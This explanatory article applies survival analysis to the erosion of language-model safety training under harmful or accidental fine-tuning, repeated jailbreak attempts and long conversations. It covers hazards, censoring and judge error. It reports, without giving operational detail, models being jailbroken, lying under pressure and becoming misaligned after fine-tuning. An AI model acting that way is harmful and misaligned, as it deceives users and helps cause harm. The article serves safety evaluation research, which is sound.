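# Measuring how long safety training lasts under fine-tuning, drift and jailbreak attempts

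## Safety training, its erosion, and the idea of a hazard

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. Developers do it after the model has learned to predict text and before they release it. The resulting behavior can weaken when someone trains the model further, when a conversation lasts many turns, or when a user repeats a forbidden request until the model answers. Researchers can measure how long the behavior lasts with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death or the breakdown of a machine.

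### What safety training adds, and what takes it away

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods of safety training as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization, and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. Preference optimization takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or another AI system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The effect can be shallow. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens (word fragments) of an answer and on a sparse set of the model's parameters, which would help explain why refusals can disappear so quickly.

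Honesty needs a more careful definition because people often confuse it with accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is made so that the listener will accept it as true. They treat the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and compare it with the model's answer when a prompt pressures it to say something false. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is inaccurate but honest. None of the early-2025 models in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so models may often be dishonest even before their safety training erodes.

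Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new, usually small, dataset. At each gradient step, the training program runs a few examples through the model, measures how much the output differs from the desired answers, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers. A full run went through the set three times, with eight examples per step, for a total of 3,375 steps. They tested the model at 21 checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. This was a deliberate attack, but *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for safeguards, also recognizes accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its refusals.

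A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets around a model's safety rules and produces an answer the model would normally refuse, without changing its weights. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, and others build up to it over a conversation. Repeating the same prompt can also work, because most deployed models choose their words partly at random.

The standard measure of this damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model does not refuse, or that a judge scores as answered harmfully. These two criteria can give different results. Wang and colleagues compute ASR by searching each response for refusal phrases, and separately have another language model grade harmfulness from 1 to 5. A rambling answer with no refusal phrase counts as a success on the first measure but may score low on the second.

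### Why one success rate is not a lifetime

Suppose two models each face 100 harmful requests, and a tester checks every request after each of ten fine-tuning steps. Model A answers 40 of them after the first step and keeps refusing the other 60. Model B refuses all 100 for nine steps and then answers 40 at the tenth. Both finish with an ASR of 40%. A company that planned to fine-tune for only five steps would find B still refusing every request and A already answering 40, but it could not learn this from the final ASR.

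The same thing happens in real data. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sent each harmful prompt to a model up to ten times, word for word. The small model Llama 3.2 had an ASR of 5% on both prompts about illegal activities and prompts about misinformation, but the jailbreak came on the third attempt in the first category and on the seventh in the second. Each category had 20 prompts, so each figure rests on a single prompt and can do little more than illustrate the point. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) note in *Helpful to a Fault* that attack methods or models with similar final ASRs may differ in how much effort an attacker needs.

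An ASR also can't be interpreted without the attack budget. If a request counts as broken when any one of ten attempts succeeds, allowing twenty attempts can raise the ASR but cannot lower it.

### Survival, hazard and half-life

Let T be the time at which the behavior first fails. Time is measured on the study's clock, which is whatever quantity the study counts, such as gradient steps, training examples, conversation turns or attack attempts.

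The survival function is the probability that the behavior is still intact after time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far:

h(t) = P(T = t given T ≥ t)

The condition in the second formula matters. Model B above loses 40 of its 100 requests at step 10, when all 100 are still intact, so its hazard there is 40%. Had only 50 requests been intact by then, 40 failures would have meant a hazard of 80%. To be intact after t steps a request has to get past every one of them, so survival is a product:

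S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Products are hard to compare by eye, so statisticians often take the logarithm. The cumulative hazard, H(t) = −ln S(t), starts at zero and grows as risk accumulates. When the hazard at each step is small, H(t) is close to the sum of the hazards.

Now take a hazard of 5% at every step. After 10 steps the intact share is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. After 20 steps it is 36%. The second ten steps take away the same fraction as the first ten, but from a smaller stock. This is exponential decay, and it comes with a half-life, the time in which half of what remains will fail:

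half-life = ln 2 / h

With h = 0.05, the formula gives 13.9 steps. It is exact when the risk acts continuously. If the 5% risk applies once per step, the exact answer is 13.5 steps, and the relative difference shrinks as the hazard gets smaller.

Ord (2025) explains in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that when the hazard is constant, the half-life is the median time left from any starting point. No other survival curve has this property. If safe behavior on a request has held for 100 steps, it is exactly as likely to fail at the next step as it was at the first.

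Like models A and B, the 5% model has an ASR of 40% after ten steps. To compare the three if fine-tuning continues to step 20, we assume that B's hazard stays at the 40% it has reached.

| Model | Hazard at each step | Intact after 5 steps | Intact after 10 | Intact after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% at step 1, then zero | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Constant | 5% throughout | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| B | Zero for nine steps, then 40% | 100% | 60% | 0.4% |

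At step 10 the cumulative hazard is 0.51 for all three. A final ASR determines that total but not how the risk was spread over the steps, which is needed to estimate the ASR at step 20.

The survival function counts a request as lost from its first failure onward, whereas the ASR at a checkpoint counts only the requests that fail at that checkpoint. The ASR equals 1 − S(t) if all requests were intact at the start and failed requests stay failed, but under fine-tuning they do not always stay failed. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to answer harmless requests with alarming keywords added at the end, harmful compliance rose early in training and then largely disappeared by step 300.

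### What a rising or falling hazard would mean

Topol borrows engineers' terms for the two departures from a constant hazard. A falling hazard indicates "infant mortality", meaning that whatever is going to break tends to break early, and a rising hazard indicates "wear-out".

If the hazard falls over time, early testing is very useful to anyone relying on the model. Requests that the model still refuses after the first stretch will probably still be refused after the next, and a forecast that assumes a constant hazard will be too pessimistic. If the hazard rises, early testing can mislead. A developer might fine-tune for 50 steps, find every refusal in place, and continue to 500 steps because of that result, even though the hazard was low only at the start. Experiments point to both patterns. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) reviews earlier work in which refusals dropped sharply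 within five gradient steps of ordinary fine-tuning, and also cites models that stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly.

Based on this distinction, Topol suggests that a model with a low ASR but a rising hazard may be a poor choice for a long-running assistant, which seems right. Topol also suggests that a model with a higher ASR and a rapidly falling hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions. This is harder to accept, because a falling hazard is highest at the start. Brief interactions would take place in the most dangerous period, and the monitoring would have to compensate for that.

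A falling average hazard can also be misleading, because it can occur even when each request's hazard is constant. Some requests are easier to break than others, and these tend to fail first. The remaining requests are harder to break, so the average hazard of the group falls. Statisticians call such differences between requests heterogeneity, or frailty.

### How the method reached language models

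That trap has already caused trouble in a neighboring field. In May 2025 Ord reanalyzed data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord treated failure at a task as the event and measured time as how long a human would need for the same task. A constant-hazard model fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. The model predicts that the task length an agent completes 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

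Later fits suggested a falling hazard rather than a constant one. They used the Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one, and one of them put leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such fits cannot support that conclusion. If tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted shape of 0.7 is compatible with a falling, constant or even rising hazard inside each task, and rules out only within-task shapes below 0.7. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard but varied the difficulty between tasks, and got a fitted shape of 0.53. An attack success rate (ASR) averaged over a few hundred harmful requests also mixes easy and hard cases, so a fitted shape below 1 would not show that the hazard falls for individual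 requests.

Researchers studying safety and consistency began using the method at about the same time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counted how many responses to a prompt a model generated before an unsafe one appeared, and had to account for censoring, which occurs when a run ends before any failure. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) followed conversations until the model first abandoned a correct answer. In 2026, Talokar and colleagues measured the time to the first jailbreak of AI agents by the number of attack strategies tried, and Topol measured it by the number of times one prompt was repeated. In September 2026, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* modeled the hazard over an agent's successive steps, and *Escaping Alignment* tracked the share of prompts that had not yet led to a jailbreak as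 the number of randomly altered attempts grew.

All of these clocks count conversation turns, agent steps or attempts on a model whose weights stay fixed. Six differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to early December 2026, found no study that fits a hazard model to the erosion of safety training under fine-tuning. (A study published only elsewhere could have escaped them.)

Fine-tuning researchers have mostly reported how much fine-tuning they ran, rather than how long the safeguard took to fail. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests a safeguard built into a model's original training data, compares earlier safeguard studies by the largest number of steps each one tried. It adds that some of those runs were much longer than a successful attack needed, so the number of steps in a run can be much larger than the number it took for the safeguard to fail.

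The best data for estimating a hazard come from the erosion curve, a plot of ASR or a similar score against the amount of further training. Zloczower and colleagues drew 84 such curves while testing six defenses against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate (the size of each weight change), all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Only the earlier checkpoints can show whether a defense delayed the erosion. Even these curves do not give a hazard, because each point is an average harmfulness score over 1,000 requests. The average does not show which requests had failed by then, or how harmful an answer has to be to count as a failure.

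## Defining the failure, the thing that fails, and the clock

To measure lifetimes from an erosion curve, researchers need to decide what event counts as failure, what fails (a prompt, a training run or a model), and what unit to measure time in. These decisions can determine whether the same data show a rising, falling or constant hazard.

### What counts as a failure

The simplest failure event is the first harmful answer to a particular prompt, which gives each prompt its own lifetime. A developer who cares about the model as a whole may instead count it as failed when its ASR crosses a set level, such as 40%, which gives one lifetime per training run.

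Suppose that each of 300 prompts has a constant hazard of 5% per step and fails independently of the others, and that a run fails when its ASR reaches 40%. The expected ASR reaches 40% at step 10. Chance typically moves the ASR by about three percentage points, so almost every run fails between steps 8 and 12. The hazard for runs therefore rises steeply, with no failures for seven steps and then nearly all of them in quick succession, even though the hazard for each prompt is constant. A claim that safety "wears out" means little unless it specifies whether the failure is that of a prompt or a run.

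Researchers also have to decide what makes an answer harmful. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless data and scored their answers to unsafe requests with two automatic judges, one for whether the model complied and another, Llama Guard 3, for whether the answer was harmful. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, compliance rose between the first and fifth passes through the data (epochs) while harmfulness fell. Compliance and harmfulness scores also disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 outputs in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

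Some answers counted as safety failures are merely incoherent. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Qwen-3-8B's reported harmfulness rose from 7% to 36% after this training, and incoherent answers probably explain much of the rise. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside harmfulness. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and high values can expose incoherent answers.

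The safety verdict on a prompt can also depend on how the model picks its words. In greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable next token. In sampling, it draws from the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts got different verdicts across the 20 answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy answer matched the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single answer at temperature 1.0. Even with greedy decoding, 5–12% of prompts changed verdict when repeated, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

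Greedy output is better for detecting a change in the weights. Sampled output is closer to what users usually see, but the more answers a tester draws at each checkpoint, the sooner a harmful one turns up, even if the weights never change. A study that samples should fix the number of answers in advance and say how many harmful ones count as a failure.

### When a false statement is a lie

For honesty, a failure has to be a statement that contradicts what the model believes, not just a false one. The instructions for an automatic judge in *Did you lie?* (2026) also exclude evasive answers, but they count a true statement if the model believed it was false.

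This definition requires a test of belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) puts each question to the model five times with no incentive to lie, and drops the question if the answers don't agree with the facts. Ren and colleagues ask directly three times, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Their automatic procedure agreed with their hand labels for 150 examples 86.4% of the time.

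Fine-tuning can change what a model believes as well as what it states, so one belief test at the start is not enough. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), fine-tuning on flawed code lowered Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score on disinformation prompts from 71.2 to 36.8. To call such a fall a loss of honesty, a researcher has to show that the model still believes the truth, and repeating the neutral question may not show this. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned models on false facts and found that a model could state the false fact while a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, still pointed to the true one. In that case the model would answer the neutral question with the trained falsehood, and the researcher would record an honest error.

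A change of answer under pressure is a separate case. Li and colleagues count the first wrong answer after a correct one, without testing what the model believes at that point. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks a science question, asks it again on behalf of a user who claims expertise and prefers another answer, and labels a switch to that answer "sycophantic lying". That label seems too strong, because an expert's opinion is some evidence and the model may have been persuaded. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim new evidence for this reason. Asking again in a fresh conversation can't show whether the model was persuaded, because the persuasive text is no longer there. Without a test of belief inside the original conversation, "change of answer" is the safer label.

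### Prompts, runs and models

A study that tests 300 prompts at every checkpoint of one run records 300 lifetimes, but they aren't independent, because every prompt is tested on the same weights. If one gradient step badly damages refusal, the model starts failing on many prompts at once. A second run with the examples in a different order might not contain such a step.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety results vary between repeated fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each combination, and tested the models after every epoch on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. With a failure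 threshold of 75% compliance, the first model would pass at that checkpoint and the second would fail.

Some of that gap may come from the test rather than the training. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times with sampled answers, its score varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama refused to write an insult about Asian students in one answer and wrote it in another.

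Survey statisticians express the cost of related observations as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) brings to the testing of language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of prompts per run, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of prompts in the same run. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information. With 300 prompts and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is about 16, so the 300 prompts carry as much information as about 19 independent ones. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as a single prompt.

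The usual remedy is to treat each run as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error that grows when results within a cluster are positively correlated. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at random, and it resamples whole clusters instead of single answers. Neither method works well with few clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8–12%. Fine-tuning studies with three or five seeds are far below that minimum. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly.

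The right unit depends on the claim. If we only want to know how one finished model handles harmful requests in general, prompts are the unit and one run is enough. We need several runs to predict what will happen when someone else fine-tunes the same model, and several models to support a claim about a safety training method. Li and colleagues cluster their errors by conversation, which accounts for turns in the same conversation being related. But their conversations come from nine models answering the same 700 questions, so conversations that share a model or a question are related too.

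### Choosing a clock

Gradient steps, examples and epochs are interchangeable within one run if every step uses the same number of examples, but they are not interchangeable between runs. An epoch in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues covers 2,201 examples of ARC but 9,064 of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Fraser and colleagues used equal numbers of examples from Dolly and Alpaca, yet fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost them $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca because the Dolly examples contain more tokens. Epochs are also a coarse unit. By our calculation from their settings, one epoch was about 229 steps, so a refusal that disappeared within five steps would have been gone long before the first test.

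The same amount of fine-tuning can damage safety by very different amounts. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, harmfulness stayed far lower than after training on answers written by people. This suggests a clock that measures how far the model has moved instead of how long it has trained.

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it with probability q(y), then

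KL = Σ p(y) × ln[p(y) / q(y)]

with the sum running over all possible answers. Take a request that the original model refuses 90% of the time. If the fine-tuned model refuses it half the time, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37. If it refuses only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. Identical models have a divergence of zero.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that this distance, measured on the new task, predicted how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot, regardless of training method. A curve based on it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes did not predict forgetting consistently. The language-model tests covered general abilities such as common-sense reasoning and coding, but not refusal. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found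 a weaker link, a correlation of 0.52, and cases where a larger distance did not mean more forgetting.

*DataShield* (2026) measured the divergence on harmful prompts instead, and found that it stayed small after training on harmless examples selected as low-risk. Using this measure as a clock is partly circular, because a model that starts complying with harmful prompts necessarily diverges from the original on those prompts. Measuring divergence on the new task avoids this problem. Both measures can also decrease if the model drifts back toward the original, whereas a clock must only move forward.

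A hazard that is constant on one clock is constant on another only if the two clocks keep a fixed ratio. Many training runs use learning-rate warm-up, which starts with tiny weight changes and steadily increases them to full size. This breaks the ratio between a clock that counts every step equally and one that counts each step by its size. Suppose warm-up lasts 100 steps, a step at half the full learning rate counts as half a step, and the hazard is a constant 1% per full-size step.

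| Gradient steps | Equivalent full-size steps | Share of intact prompts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 12.5 | 12% |
| 51–100 | 37.5 | 31% |
| 101–150 | 50 | 39% |
| 151–200 | 50 | 39% |

Measured in gradient steps, the hazard rises during the 100 warm-up steps and then levels off. During warm-up, the cumulative hazard grows with the square of the number of steps, exactly as in a Weibull distribution with shape 2. A researcher could report this rise as wear-out when it came only from the training schedule. Many schedules also lower the learning rate toward the end, which would make the hazard fall.

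Conversation turns and attack attempts work well as units of time for models whose weights stay fixed. A company that runs a model cares about calendar time, but failure rates per day depend on both the model's weakness and its users' behavior. If the risk per attempt is constant and the number of attempts per day doubles, the daily hazard roughly doubles.

### When the judge is wrong

In most studies, another language model or a trained classifier judges the answers, and a lifetime ends at the first failure it reports. The chance of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of checkpoints. If a judge wrongly reports a failure 2% of the time at each of 20 checkpoints, and its errors are independent, a prompt that the model always refuses has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of passing all 20. The other 33% of such prompts enter the data as failures. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in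 relation to breast symptoms* estimates the same kind of risk for repeated mammograms.

Baum, Kulathinal and Auranen (2021), in *Mitigation of biases in estimating hazard ratios*, worked out what this does to a hazard while studying flu vaccines. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate κ and the test detects a true event with probability se, then

observed hazard = se × w(t) × true hazard + κ

The weight w(t) is at most 1 and accounts for units that have failed unnoticed but are still in the study. If the judge misses no failures, the observed hazard is the true hazard plus κ. False alarms can therefore make a falling hazard look constant. If the true hazard falls from 1% to almost zero and the judge has a 2% false-alarm rate, the observed hazard falls from 3% to 2%, a decline that a small study could easily miss.

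Real judges can have error rates much higher than 2%. For *SARSteer* (2025), a defense for models that take audio input, people checked 500 verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Attacks that try thousands of variants of a request benefit most from such errors. Judges can also miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that general language models did this, while a dedicated classifier flagged too much.

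One remedy is to count a failure only if two successive checkpoints show it. If errors are independent, this cuts the false failures in the 2% example from 33% to less than 1%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* supports the principle, as it found that evaluations are more reliable when they collect several flagged answers per harmful behavior. But a judge that misreads one answer will probably misread a nearly identical answer at the next checkpoint, so a second judge or a newly sampled answer gives better confirmation. The rule also discards brief failures and can't confirm one that first appears at the last checkpoint.

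A sample of answers labelled by people allows a direct correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that, applied to ASR, reads

corrected ASR = (reported ASR + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₀ is the share of harmless answers the judge passes and q₁ the share of harmful answers it catches. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, a reported ASR of 20% becomes 7.4% (our calculation). In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. The labels should come from several checkpoints, because fine-tuning can change the style of the answers and with it the judge's error rates. Even then, the formula corrects only the share of failures at a checkpoint and does not identify which prompts failed.

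A misclassification model corrects the lifetimes themselves. Wang, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, used one for Alzheimer's disease, which doctors often diagnose late or wrongly. Say that refusal of a prompt fails at checkpoint 5 but the judge first flags it at checkpoint 7, so the judge was right four times, missed the failure twice and then caught it. If the judge passes a harmless answer with probability φ and catches a harmful one with probability θ, this sequence has probability φ⁴ × (1 − θ)² × θ. Because the true failure time is unknown, the model averages over every possible time, weighted by the hazard, and finds the hazard that best fits all the verdicts. Researchers without human labels can repeat the fit for a range of plausible error rates and check whether their conclusion holds. If they can get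 some labels, *An augmented likelihood approach for the Cox proportional hazards model* shows how to combine error-prone reports with a more reliable assessment, which here could be a human check of the final checkpoint.

### When refusal comes back

These corrections assume that a failed unit stays failed, but refusal can return, as it did by step 300 in one run of *Safety Offset Learning*. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, ending close to where it had started for both of their 8-billion-parameter models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples reversed the broad misalignment that a model had developed after training on insecure code.

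Fraser and colleagues, from the same Canadian research institute, saw no such recovery. In their runs, the score rose or stayed high with further training. The studies used different data and models, but they also defined failure differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Fraser's team counted compliance as failure, while the later study mainly counted harmfulness. These two measures moved in opposite directions for Llama-3.2-1B.

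When failed prompts can recover, the time of first failure and the state at time t measure different things. Suppose an intact prompt fails with probability 5% at each step, and a failed one recovers with probability 10%. After 20 steps, 64% of prompts have failed at least once, but only 32% are in a failed state. After 50 steps, the figures are 92% and 33%. The share that has ever failed approaches 100%, while the share in a failed state levels off at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third.

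A developer who will release only the final checkpoint needs the second figure. First failure matters more when a single harmful answer does lasting damage, for instance if users can access the model throughout its updates. To estimate the second figure over time, researchers need a multi-state model, which has one hazard for moving from intact to failed and another for moving back. Such a model depends even more on an accurate judge, because one false alarm between two correct verdicts of "intact" looks like a failure followed by a recovery.

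## Handling runs that end before the behavior fails

Researchers rarely observe exactly when a behavior fails, because they test the model only at checkpoints and many fine-tuning runs end with the behavior intact. A failure time is censored when researchers know only that it came after, before or between certain times. For example, if a model refuses every harmful request for 400 steps and the run then stops, they know only that its failure time is above 400. An estimate that ignores this information will usually be biased.

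### Kinds of censoring

A run is right-censored if the behavior is still intact when observation ends. If a developer fine-tunes a model for 1,000 steps and it still refuses at the last test, we know only that the failure time T is more than 1,000 steps. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trains models that take text and images to stay safe over many turns of conversation. It ends each test dialogue after ten turns and treats dialogues without a failure as right-censored.

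Interval censoring comes from testing only at checkpoints. If a model refuses a request at step 200 and answers it at step 300, the failure happened between those steps. Almost every failure time under fine-tuning is interval-censored, because testing after each step would take too much compute.

Left censoring occurs when the behavior has already failed at the first test. If that test comes after a full epoch, the failure may have happened at any step before it. The original model may also have answered the request before any fine-tuning, so there was no refusal to lose. A test at step 0 shows which requests these are. For example, suppose the original model answers 20 of 100 requests, and the model at the first checkpoint answers those and four more. The hazard in the first interval is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Without the test at step 0, all 24 answers would count as failures and the hazard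 would appear to be 24%.

*TAF-MED* (2026) applies this rule to three-turn conversations with users who say they intend to treat themselves medically. It counts a collapse only if the model's first answer was safe and a later one was unsafe, and it reports how many conversations qualified for each model. This number matters because a model that fails most scenarios at the first turn is scored only on the ones it handles best, so its collapse rate can look better than that of a safer model. *TAF-MED* also ranks its eight models by first-turn failures and checks how closely that ranking matches the one by collapse rate.

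Informative censoring is the most harmful kind, because the reason for stopping is connected to the failure itself. Suppose a run counts as failed when its ASR reaches 40%. A developer sees the ASR climb from 5% to 30% and stops the run to save the model. The run enters the data as intact, although it was probably about to fail, and the runs that continue are the sturdier ones. The survival estimate then comes out too high. A researcher who saves computing time by stopping the runs that look safest creates the opposite bias. Stopping at a step count fixed in advance creates neither. (Runs that end through some other event, such as a collapse of the model's general abilities, raise a separate problem of competing risks.)

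### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The standard way to use right-censored runs is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each time tᵢ when failures appear, it divides the number of failures dᵢ by the number of runs still under observation and intact just before, nᵢ. It then multiplies the surviving shares together:

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all failure times tᵢ up to t

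This is the product formula for survival, with each hazard replaced by its observed value. A run that ends before the behavior fails counts in nᵢ until it ends and does not count as a failure.

Suppose a researcher tests ten fine-tuning runs every 100 steps. Four fail the tests at steps 200, 300, 300 and 500. Two others stop with the behavior intact, after their tests at steps 300 and 400. In the last four, the behavior is intact at step 1,000.

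| Step | Runs at risk | Failures | Stopped intact | Share surviving this test | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6/6 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4/4 | 0.56 |

The Kaplan–Meier estimate at step 1,000 is 0.56. Dropping the two stopped runs leaves four survivors out of eight, or 0.50, which is too low because it ignores that both runs passed the high-risk test at step 300. Counting them as survivors gives six out of ten, or 0.60, which is too high because one of the five runs that continued past step 400 failed soon afterward. The Kaplan–Meier estimator in effect assumes that the stopped runs would have done as well as the runs that continued.

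That assumption fails under informative censoring. If the researcher stopped both runs because their safety was slipping, and both would have failed at the next test, the true share of survivors is four out of ten, or 0.40. If both would have passed, it is 0.60. The true share lies between these limits whatever the reason for stopping. Reporting both limits requires no extra tests, and they stay close together if few runs stop early.

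The Kaplan–Meier estimator only makes a difference when runs that haven't failed stop at different times. Talokar and colleagues stop every attack after ten strategies, *SaFeR-Steer* stops every dialogue after ten turns, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* stops every episode after 20 steps. With a common limit and no earlier stops, the Kaplan–Meier curve is just the share of cases still intact at each point. The curve is still useful because it shows how failures accumulate over the run. In *SaFeR-Steer*, for example, survival for the original models often fell below 50% within ten turns, while the specially trained versions stayed higher on every test set.

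### Greenwood's standard error

Ten runs can't pin down a survival probability very precisely. The usual standard error is Greenwood's, from 1926:

SE = Ŝ(t) × √(sum of dᵢ / [nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)])

For the ten runs, the sum at step 1,000 is 1/90 + 2/63 + 1/20, or 0.093. Its square root is 0.305, and multiplying by 0.56 gives a standard error of 0.17. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 0.23 to 0.89. The differences among 0.50, 0.56 and 0.60 are small compared with this uncertainty. In a study of 1,000 runs, the uncertainty would mostly disappear, but the bias from treating stopped runs wrongly would remain.

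The simple interval can include impossible values, reaching 1.09 at step 200. A common remedy is to calculate the interval for ln(−ln Ŝ) and convert it back, which keeps it between 0 and 1. At step 1,000 this gives an interval of 0.20 to 0.81.

Greenwood's formula also assumes that units are independent. Talokar and colleagues apply it to 176 prompts, which are 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes for different wordings of the same task, the design effect would be 2.5 and the real standard error would be about 1.6 times the formula's.

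The formula does not give a useful standard error before the first failure. All ten runs are intact at step 100, so Ŝ is 1, every dᵢ is zero, and the standard error is zero. Ten intact runs do not prove that failure is impossible, so data without failures need a different method.

### When tests leave gaps

The Kaplan–Meier curve above drops at the steps where tests detected failures, which is later than the failures occurred. If all runs share the same checkpoints and stop only at checkpoints, the estimates at those steps are still sound. The curve is too high between checkpoints.

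When runs have different checkpoints or some tests are missing, researchers can use the Turnbull estimator, which Bruce Turnbull published in 1976. It finds the failure probabilities for each interval that make the observed data most likely, usually by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it.

Suppose six runs are tested at steps 100 and 200. Two fail by step 100, one fails between steps 100 and 200, and two are intact at step 200. The sixth has failed by step 200, but its checkpoint from step 100 was lost, so it could have failed in either interval. The estimator starts by splitting this failure equally between the two intervals. The first interval then has 2.5 of the 4 failures, or 62.5%, so the estimator next assigns it 62.5% of the uncertain failure. This raises its share of all failures to 65.6%, and repeating the calculation brings the share to two thirds. The final count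 is 2.67 failures in the first interval and 1.33 in the second, and estimated survival is 0.56 at step 100 and 0.33 at step 200. Dating the uncertain failure to step 200, when it was detected, would have given an estimated survival of 0.67 at step 100.

The Turnbull estimator can't determine when failures occurred within an interval in which nobody tested. To find out whether refusals disappear in the first five steps or the first fifty, researchers need to test earlier checkpoints.

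### Restricted mean survival time

A single number is often useful for comparing models, but the ten-run curve has no median lifetime because it never falls to 0.5. The ordinary mean can't be calculated either, because nobody knows how long the four intact runs would have lasted.

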